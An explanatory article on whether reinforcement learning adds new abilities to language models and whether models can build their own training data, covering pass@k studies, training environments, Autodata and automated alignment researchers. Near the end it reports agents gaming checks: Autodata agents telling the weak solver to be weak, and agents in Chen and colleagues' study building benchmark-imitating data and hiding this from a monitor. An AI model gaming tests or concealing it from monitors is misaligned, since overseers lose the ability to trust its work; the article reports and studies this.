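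So practice can start without demonstrations of the hard task, as long as somebody finds suitable easier tasks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that a model needs some outside structure when all its attempts fail. Easier versions are simple to make for a puzzle with adjustable size, but less obvious for a new scientific theory.

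### New ability or better reliability?

Practice makes a language model more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether it also lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its probability of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

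Suppose a test has two problems. Before practice, a model solves one 30% of the time and the other 1%. After practice, it solves the easier one 90% of the time and never solves the harder one.

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 15.5% | 96% |
| After practice | 45% | 50% |

The practised model is much better for someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer problems when given many attempts. On any single problem, a higher chance of success per attempt raises pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct) for every k. A practised model can therefore fall behind at large k only if practice has made some problems harder for it.

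Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The practised models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models, called base models, solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics and science benchmark called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than the practised model at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

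The base models also gave high probability to the solutions that the practised models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that practice had made the models better at finding solutions they could already reach. However, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was well ahead of its base model at every k they tested, so copying a stronger teacher added solutions that practice alone hadn't.

Lucky guesses may explain part of why base models overtake practised ones in mathematics, but probably not most of it. A model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right number by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct, and reports that practised models then do better than base models at every k. But Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky guesses by reading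 the base model's solutions to 25 school maths questions that it rarely got right, and they found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. Base models also overtook practised ones at programming, where a guess almost never passes every test.

### Longer practice and unfamiliar tasks

Yue and colleagues may also have tested models that hadn't practised for long enough. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites evidence from a project called ProRL that prolonged reinforcement learning can uncover behaviour the base model doesn't show even after extensive sampling.

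*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Luck alone would produce some changes in both directions, because a solution that appears once in thousands of attempts may not appear again, but it wouldn't produce more than three times as many losses as gains.

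On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL succeeded on the first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model scored 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%. ProRL stayed ahead on three other tasks, however many attempts the models had.

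Wu and colleagues also trained one base model on the same dataset, once with reinforcement learning and once with imitation. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt per problem (40.8% to 36.0%), but imitation scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% to 55.2%).

Practice seems to add more on tasks that the base model knows little about. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that works with images had to find its way through mazes. Before practice, it never solved a maze of five or more steps, even with 512 attempts. Practice extended its range from two steps to about six.

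### What the 2026 experiments add

Much of this evidence comes from small models. Tang and colleagues trained a trillion-parameter model through practice, without any human-written solutions. The share of problems it could solve within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its success rate on the first attempt kept rising. They call these phases "discovery" and "sharpening". If this is typical of large models, both sides of the dispute are partly right, and experiments on small models may understate how much ability practice can add.

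*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that models lose solutions when they practise too much on problems they can already solve. Practising only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's, while practising on problems with more successes could lower it. The failed problems weren't necessarily impossible for the model, since a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem fails eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that most of the benefit of its method came from preserving the ability to solve problems the base model could occasionally solve, though it tested only one family of models on two mathematics benchmarks.

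*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. The experiments on overtraining suggest that developers can reduce this loss by choosing problems carefully, so dataset construction matters even when the model writes all the solutions.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) traces most of the gain from reinforcement learning to a small number of tokens that the practised model chose differently. In its experiment, a 4-billion-parameter base model wrote solutions to AIME problems, but the practised model's preferred token was used wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed only about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Favouring solutions to which the base model already assigned high probability, much like lowering the temperature, did not consistently recover the gain.

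On long tasks, better reliability can amount to a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that a model's chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps. If a problem takes 40 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it solves the problem about 6 times in 10 million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it solves the problem 13% of the time. None of the steps is new to the model, but it can now solve a problem that it would almost never have solved in 1,024 attempts.

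What a base model "could already do" therefore depends on how many attempts it is allowed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. For a practical purpose such as proving a theorem, a solution that would take a trillion attempts to find is out of reach.

### New mathematics

The pass@k experiments use problems whose answers people already know, but in 2026 AI systems also solved famous open problems in mathematics. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

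By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says that if a function built from polynomials passes a certain test at every point, it must have an inverse that is also built from polynomials.

No demonstration in the models' training data contained these results, so a model can achieve things people haven't shown it. But it is unclear from the results how much reinforcement learning contributed. Leading models learn from an enormous amount of human mathematics before they practise, and they can use a lot of computing power on a single problem, as AlphaGo Zero does when it searches. To measure the contribution of reinforcement learning, researchers would have to test the same model on the same problem, with the same number of attempts, before and after that training. Outsiders can't do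 this with OpenAI's internal model.

The Jacobian counterexample illustrates how checking and search depend on each other. The mathematician Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. A computer can check such a counterexample by multiplying out the polynomials to confirm that the function passes the test, then confirming that two different inputs give the same output. A check this fast lets a system try many candidates, but something still had to direct the search towards promising ones. That direction could have come from imitation, practice, or both.

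### Work that is hard to check

Most work has no verifier as fast or reliable as this. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. The best result was in analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

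On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. Practice in mathematics, by contrast, seems to teach models to recheck their work. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the practised model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for its base model. Rechecking a calculation raises the chance of passing, so a verifier rewards it. But a model is rewarded for noticing that its report doesn't emphasize the main finding only if a person or another model grades the report.

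Models would be cheap graders, but Epoch AI also found that they ranked their own output above better human work. A model trained on those rankings could learn to keep its faults.

These tests fit the idea that practice mainly improves what a verifier can measure, but they don't establish it. Epoch AI's tasks may also be hard because they are long, or because few recordings exist of how researchers do them, as Reed would expect. They come from one organisation with a high standard, and an average of 82% is not far below that standard.

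In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The boundary between the two kinds of task can move. For example, mathematicians used to have to read every proof to check it. Software can now check any proof written in a formal language, but mathematicians still have to judge whether the theorem was worth proving.

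## Whether models can build good training data themselves

People still choose most of the tasks that models practise on and write most of the checks. If models could take over this work, a model's ability would depend much less on its builders' skill.

### How people build training data now

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI developers and at the companies that sell them training environments. One typical product is a copy of Excel. A task might ask the model to make a table of revenue by region from raw data, and a grader compares the result with a reference solution. A single copy of the software can support hundreds of tasks like this. The rough prices are:

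| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| An unusually complex software task | $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack | $300,000 |

SemiAnalysis, which covers the chip and AI industries, has counted more than 35 companies that sell environments. It also reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies.

These prices are small next to the cost of computing power. Ten thousand tasks at $2,000 each would cost $20 million, while OpenAI is projected to spend about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026. Mechanize estimates that developers use about $2,400 of computing power on each task during training, so a cheap task with a faulty grader can easily waste more money than it saves.

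The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried more about quality. Graders rarely work on the first attempt. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may pass the tests by copying the official fix from a later version of the project's code. One founder said finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is the main bottleneck. Contractors may also hand the job to a language model.

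McIntyre disagrees about the supply of experts, at least in his field. His company builds environments that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. He told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world", meaning people who are very good at attacking systems to find their weaknesses. Both views could be right, since many more people know how to do routine tasks, such as filing an expense report, than know how to red team at that level.

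Companies handle the shortage differently. Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* features a legal environment that the data company Mercor built with lawyers from top firms. In *Sweatshop data is over*, Mechanize founders Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) want full-time specialists who spend months on an environment, instead of contractors who each do a small piece.

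According to Barber and Denain's interviewees, writing a good task depends more on knowledge of the field and long experience with models than on skill in machine learning. One interviewee thought a heavy user of a coding agent might know better than an AI researcher where the best models fail. That knowledge goes out of date with each new model.

### Why an example's value changes

A task is useful for practice only if the model sometimes solves it and sometimes doesn't. If a model solves a task with probability p, then eight attempts include at least one success and one failure with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

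| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that eight attempts have mixed results |
|---|---|
| 2% | 15% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 98% | 15% |

As a model's success rate on a task rises from 2% to 98%, the task goes from nearly useless for training to very useful, then back to nearly useless. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, and one would discard a task at around 70% and move on to harder ones. A task builder therefore has to know how good the model is now and roughly how good it will be later in training.

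When a model learns by imitation, its loss on a text is an unreliable guide to whether the text is worth training on. If the model already gives the next token a probability of 99%, its loss on that token is 0.01 and it has almost nothing left to learn from it. A high loss is harder to interpret, because a surprising token might be a new fact, a typing error or a stranger's phone number. A developer who keeps only the text that the model predicts badly will therefore keep typing errors and phone numbers along with new facts.

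In 2022, Ben Sorscher and colleagues studied data pruning, which means discarding the least useful examples. They showed in theory that if developers could rank examples well enough, error could fall exponentially as the pruned dataset grows, instead of following the much slower power laws of ordinary training. They also found that it's best to keep the hard examples when data is plentiful and the easy ones when it's scarce.

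An example's value also depends on what else the model trains on. A second copy of a good explanation adds little, and a four-hop question teaches more to a model that has already learned to answer two-hop and three-hop questions. Scoring examples separately and adding up the scores therefore doesn't give the value of the whole dataset. The reliable way to measure that value is to train a model on the dataset.

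### Agents that choose and repair data

AI agents could run repetitive experiments such as training a model on each candidate dataset. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 665,000 examples of instructions about images and asked them to choose 10,000. The model and the training method stayed fixed. Each agent had ten tries and saw its scores after each.

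| Training data | Average score on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8 |
| 10,000 random examples | 31.9 |
| 10,000 examples chosen by ICONS, a published method | 33.3 |
| 10,000 examples chosen by Claude Code | 33.7 |
| All 665,000 examples | 37.1 |

ICONS estimates how much each example would help with each of several tasks and keeps the ones that help with many of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did slightly better, although its score is the best of ten tries. The best of ten random selections scored 32.5, which is a fairer comparison than the average of 31.9.

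The agents' searches were narrow. In one of Claude Code's runs, only two of the ten tries used a new kind of selection rule, and most of the others changed how many examples came from each source. Giving agents a list of strategies or access to research papers didn't fix this, but requiring them to cite and adapt a published method at every step did. Under that requirement, the agent kept the examples with the highest loss and added a filter for noisy ones, which addresses the problem of typing errors and phone numbers. Its selection beat the published methods while using a tenth as much data.

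The agent could combine ideas from human papers into something better than any of them, but it needed people to tell it to look for a new idea.

*AutoDataBench* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave seven leading models three jobs. One was to repair a corrupted set of examples of how to use software tools. Another was to organise examples for training a search model. The third was to turn Wikipedia summaries into questions and answers that would teach recent facts to talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931. The models saw their scores on one test as they worked, while a second test stayed hidden.

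| Job | Test | Starting point | Human reference | Seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Visible | 70.5 | 81.7 | 80.8–82.0 |
| | Hidden | 55.2 | 60.2 | 57.3–59.4 |
| Organise | Visible | 34.4 | 40.6 | 36.2–40.5 |
| | Hidden | 31.1 | 34.8 | 26.2–30.2 |
| Write | Visible | 39.1 | 48.4 | 48.4–60.6 |
| | Hidden | 47.8 | 48.6 | 47.2–50.4 |

The repair result is impressive because the human reference started from the clean data, while the models had to find the errors themselves. In the writing job, the best model beat the human reference by 12 points, but that reference was a weak baseline because the humans used only keywords and simple rules to pick out facts.

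On the search job, the models improved the visible score by up to six points, but all of them did worse than a random selection on the hidden test. The human reference improved both scores. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest visible score of the seven models and the lowest hidden score. It had built good data for the test it could see, but a developer who wants a generally capable model needs data that also helps on tests nobody has written yet.

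### Autodata

Selecting and repairing data requires a supply of examples to start from. Meta's *Autodata*, which the company published in April 2026, writes new ones. An agent reads a computer science paper and then repeats these steps:

1. A model writes a question about the paper, a reference answer and a marking guide.
2. Another model checks that the question is clear and doesn't give away the answer.
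3. A weak model with 4 billion parameters and a strong one with 397 billion each try the question three times, and a judge marks their answers.
4. The agent keeps the question if the strong model does well and beats the weak one by at least 20 percentage points. Otherwise it explains what went wrong and asks for a new question from a different angle.

When Meta simply prompted a model to write questions, the weak solver scored 71.4% on them and the strong solver 73.3%, a gap of 1.9 points. On the questions the agent kept, the weak solver scored 43.7% and the strong solver 77.8%, a gap of 34.1 points.

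Part of this increase was inevitable, because the agent throws away every question with a gap below 20 points. The more informative result is that the agent found suitable questions at all, producing 2,117 from just over 10,000 papers. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), the fuller account, describes a stricter version in which the gap reached 31.4 points. An accepted question took 6.6 rounds on average, and 80% of failed rounds failed because the question was too easy.

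Meta also had a second agent improve the first one's instructions. The second agent read records of failed attempts, edited the instructions, and kept an edit only if more questions then passed on papers set aside for testing. The pass rate rose from 12.8% to 42.4% in the April account and from 62.1% to 79.6% in the later paper. Both report 126 accepted edits out of 233, so the figures probably differ because Meta changed how it measured success. One useful but unexpected edit removed deductions for errors, because they often lowered the scores of the strong model's good answers.

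The more important test is whether training on the questions improves a model. Kulikov and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on about 1,300 questions from each source. On a test made of the agent's harder questions, the model scored 0.366 before training, 0.500 after training on simply prompted questions and 0.632 after training on the agent's. Training on the agent's questions also produced a better score on a test made of the simply prompted questions (0.774 against 0.727). But Kimi-K2.6 wrote the questions and marking guides and also graded the answers in both training and testing, so some of the gain could come from learning Kimi-K2.6's biases.

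Their experiment with legal questions is more convincing, because it used an outside benchmark and a second grader, GPT-5.

| Model | Score on PRBench-Legal |
|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, no extra training | 0.280 |
| Same, trained on simply prompted questions | 0.377 |
| 397 billion parameters, no extra training | 0.404 |
| 4 billion parameters, trained on the agent's questions | 0.441 |

The small model overtook the model that had served as the strong solver. The agent had also solved the opposite of the earlier problem. Legal questions generated by simple prompting were too hard for the small model, which averaged 16% on them and often scored zero on nearly every attempt. The agent made them easier, which raised the average to 28% and narrowed the gap between the solvers. So questions help when the model being trained can partly answer them, and a wide gap isn't valuable in itself.

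The benefit was smaller on mathematics and physics problems, where accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points with the agent's problems and 2.4 with the existing ones. On the agent's own problems, about half of the newly correct answers came from the model no longer running out of space before it finished.

Some agents cheated by changing the weak solver's prompt to tell it to be weak, which widens the gap without improving the question. Meta tightened the procedure to prevent this. It also found that some questions depended on particular experimental numbers in a paper, when the aim was to teach reasoning that applies elsewhere, and such questions can pass every automatic check.

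Autodata still relies on people's work for its computer science and legal questions, which start from research papers and court documents. Its mathematics and physics problems start from problems that a language model wrote. Autodata also relies on a solver a hundred times larger than the model it trains. Meta notes that the weak and strong solvers could be the same model, with the strong one getting more time to think or extra information. That would be a form of amplification. A developer would need something like it to improve a leading model, because no stronger solver exists. But the reported experiments all used the larger solver.

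### Models that set their own tasks

Some systems try to work without the human documents or the stronger solver. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 project, one model proposes reasoning tasks written as short programs and then solves them. Running the programs gives the correct answers, and the model earns a reward for proposing tasks that it solves only some of the time. This practice requires no outside examples, though the model has already been trained on human text.

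R-Zero, from the same year, uses one copy of a model, the challenger, to write mathematics problems and another, the solver, to answer them. No program supplies the answers, so the solver's most common answer to each problem counts as correct. The challenger is rewarded most for problems on which only about half of the solver's answers match the most common one. Those problems are the right difficulty for learning, but their most common answers are also the least likely to be right. As the problems get harder, the solver learns from more wrong answers.

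*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) lists the correctness of tasks, their variety, and whether skills transfer to tasks the system didn't invent as open problems for systems that create their own tasks. Code helps with correctness but not with variety or transfer. For example, a model could write many correct programs that are all much alike.

### When a model's own output makes it worse

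Loss of variety can damage a model even if everything it writes is correct. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a certain fact, and a perfect imitator writes 10,000 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, a model trained only on these documents can't learn the fact, and neither can any model trained only on its output. Common facts survive much longer, so the data slowly loses its rare parts. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse and demonstrated it in language models in 2024.

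The damage depends on discarding the original data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that models didn't collapse when each generation trained on the original data plus all the machine-written data so far. A verifier can also help by removing some of the errors that would otherwise build up.

Machine-written text can help a model get more out of human text. Yang (2026) gave several examples in his doctoral defence at Stanford. In one, he started with 265 little-known stories and articles, about 1.8 million tokens in total, and tested an 8-billion-parameter model on questions about them. Training on simple paraphrases didn't work well because they lacked variety. So he had a language model list the people, things and ideas in each text and write about how they relate to each other. Training on this material raised the model's accuracy without the texts from 39.5%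 to 56.2%. The original model scored 60.4% when it could read the relevant text, so the training gave it about four-fifths of the benefit of having the text.

The machine-written text presented the same facts in many more combinations. This fits the finding that small models couldn't combine facts about invented people until they had been trained on text that combined them.

Yang also tested whether a model could produce useful pre-training text without help from a stronger model. He paired documents on similar subjects, trained a model to write one document in a pair after reading the other, and used it to write many new documents. He then trained a new model on the real and machine-written text together, and compared it with one that used the same computing power to repeat the real text and one that had unlimited real text. Without any new human data, adding the machine-written text gave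 about 40% of the improvement over repetition that unlimited real text did.

As Yang put it, "Human data is better, but AI data is infinite." Machine-written data is therefore most useful when a developer has some good human data but can't get more.

### Automated researchers

PostTrainBench, a 2026 benchmark, gives an agent a model and limited computing power and lets it choose both the data and the training method. A good score could come from either, so Yuan and colleagues held everything except the data fixed.

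Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that such benchmarks are too narrow. He thinks over 90% of the difficulty in this stage of training is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. Agents are good at improving one metric, but the best researchers have to balance many. The hidden search test in *AutoDataBench* supports this concern.

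The most ambitious experiment so far is in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train the behaviour out of a small open model, and each proposal got about half an hour on one GPU. The agents saw each other's results and continued for up to 48 hours.

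For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The human researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and differed only by random noise, the best score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both improved the scores and preserved the model's general abilities, and many researchers would probably have fixed such a problem after one test run. But the agents' methods also worked on larger models and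 on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen, so luck can't explain all of their success.

The comparison also provides fairly little evidence about dataset construction, because the agents could change the training objective as well as the data, and Chen and colleagues found that the objective mattered more. Larger training sets didn't improve scores.

In another of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, by creating training data alone. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had built a set of roughly 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours. The released Claude Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

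In Autodata, a large model helped build data for a much smaller one. Here a model built useful data for one slightly stronger than itself, as AI systems would have to do to keep improving their successors. But the early version had already had some training on related data, and the same audit guided the search and measured the result. A small dataset can be enough when the target is ten known behaviours and the model can already behave well, but it wouldn't be enough to teach a new profession.

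Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In ten of these, the agent built training data that imitated the benchmark and tried to hide this from the monitor. None of the cheating attempts became a winning method. An agent that hid its cheating better would be a serious problem for anyone who relied on it to build datasets, because people can't read all the data.

### Judging an idea before testing it

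All of these agents learned what worked by running many quick experiments. When experiments are slow, a researcher has to judge which ones are worth running. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them out of five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher was confident and scored one at least two points higher than the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these choices. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%.

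With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score 60% or more about one time in thirty, so even the best of the many models tested may have no skill at this. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best on general agent benchmarks.

People find this difficult too. The researchers' estimated agreement before they discussed the proposals was only 53%. The test also measures agreement with researchers rather than whether a proposal would succeed, so a model could lose marks for correctly disagreeing with them. None of the choices were between datasets, so the result bears on dataset construction mainly because someone building a dataset also has to decide which problem is worth months of work before they have any scores to guide them.

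Models do better when a proposal contains a definite mistake. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) paired experiments from published papers with versions that had a small change introducing a flaw. Claude Opus 5 picked the sound version 77.9% of the time. But models often changed their answer when the two versions swapped places, and they tended to prefer flawed designs that looked more specific or conventional.

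The most direct evidence on judging data comes from Yuan and colleagues, who had two models predict the effect of each dataset before training on it. For the search job, GPT-5.6-Sol's predictions were off by 0.64 points on average and Kimi-3's by 1.55. But scores may change little between rounds, so predicting no change might have been nearly as accurate.

This judgement matters more when each test takes longer. With half-hour training runs, one GPU can test 48 ideas a day. A developer who repeated the full 56-day training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for each idea could test about six a year. Tests on small models are much quicker, but they can mislead developers about what helps a large one. For the kind of data that Reed thinks nobody can simulate, such as how customers will react to a new product, there may be no quick test.
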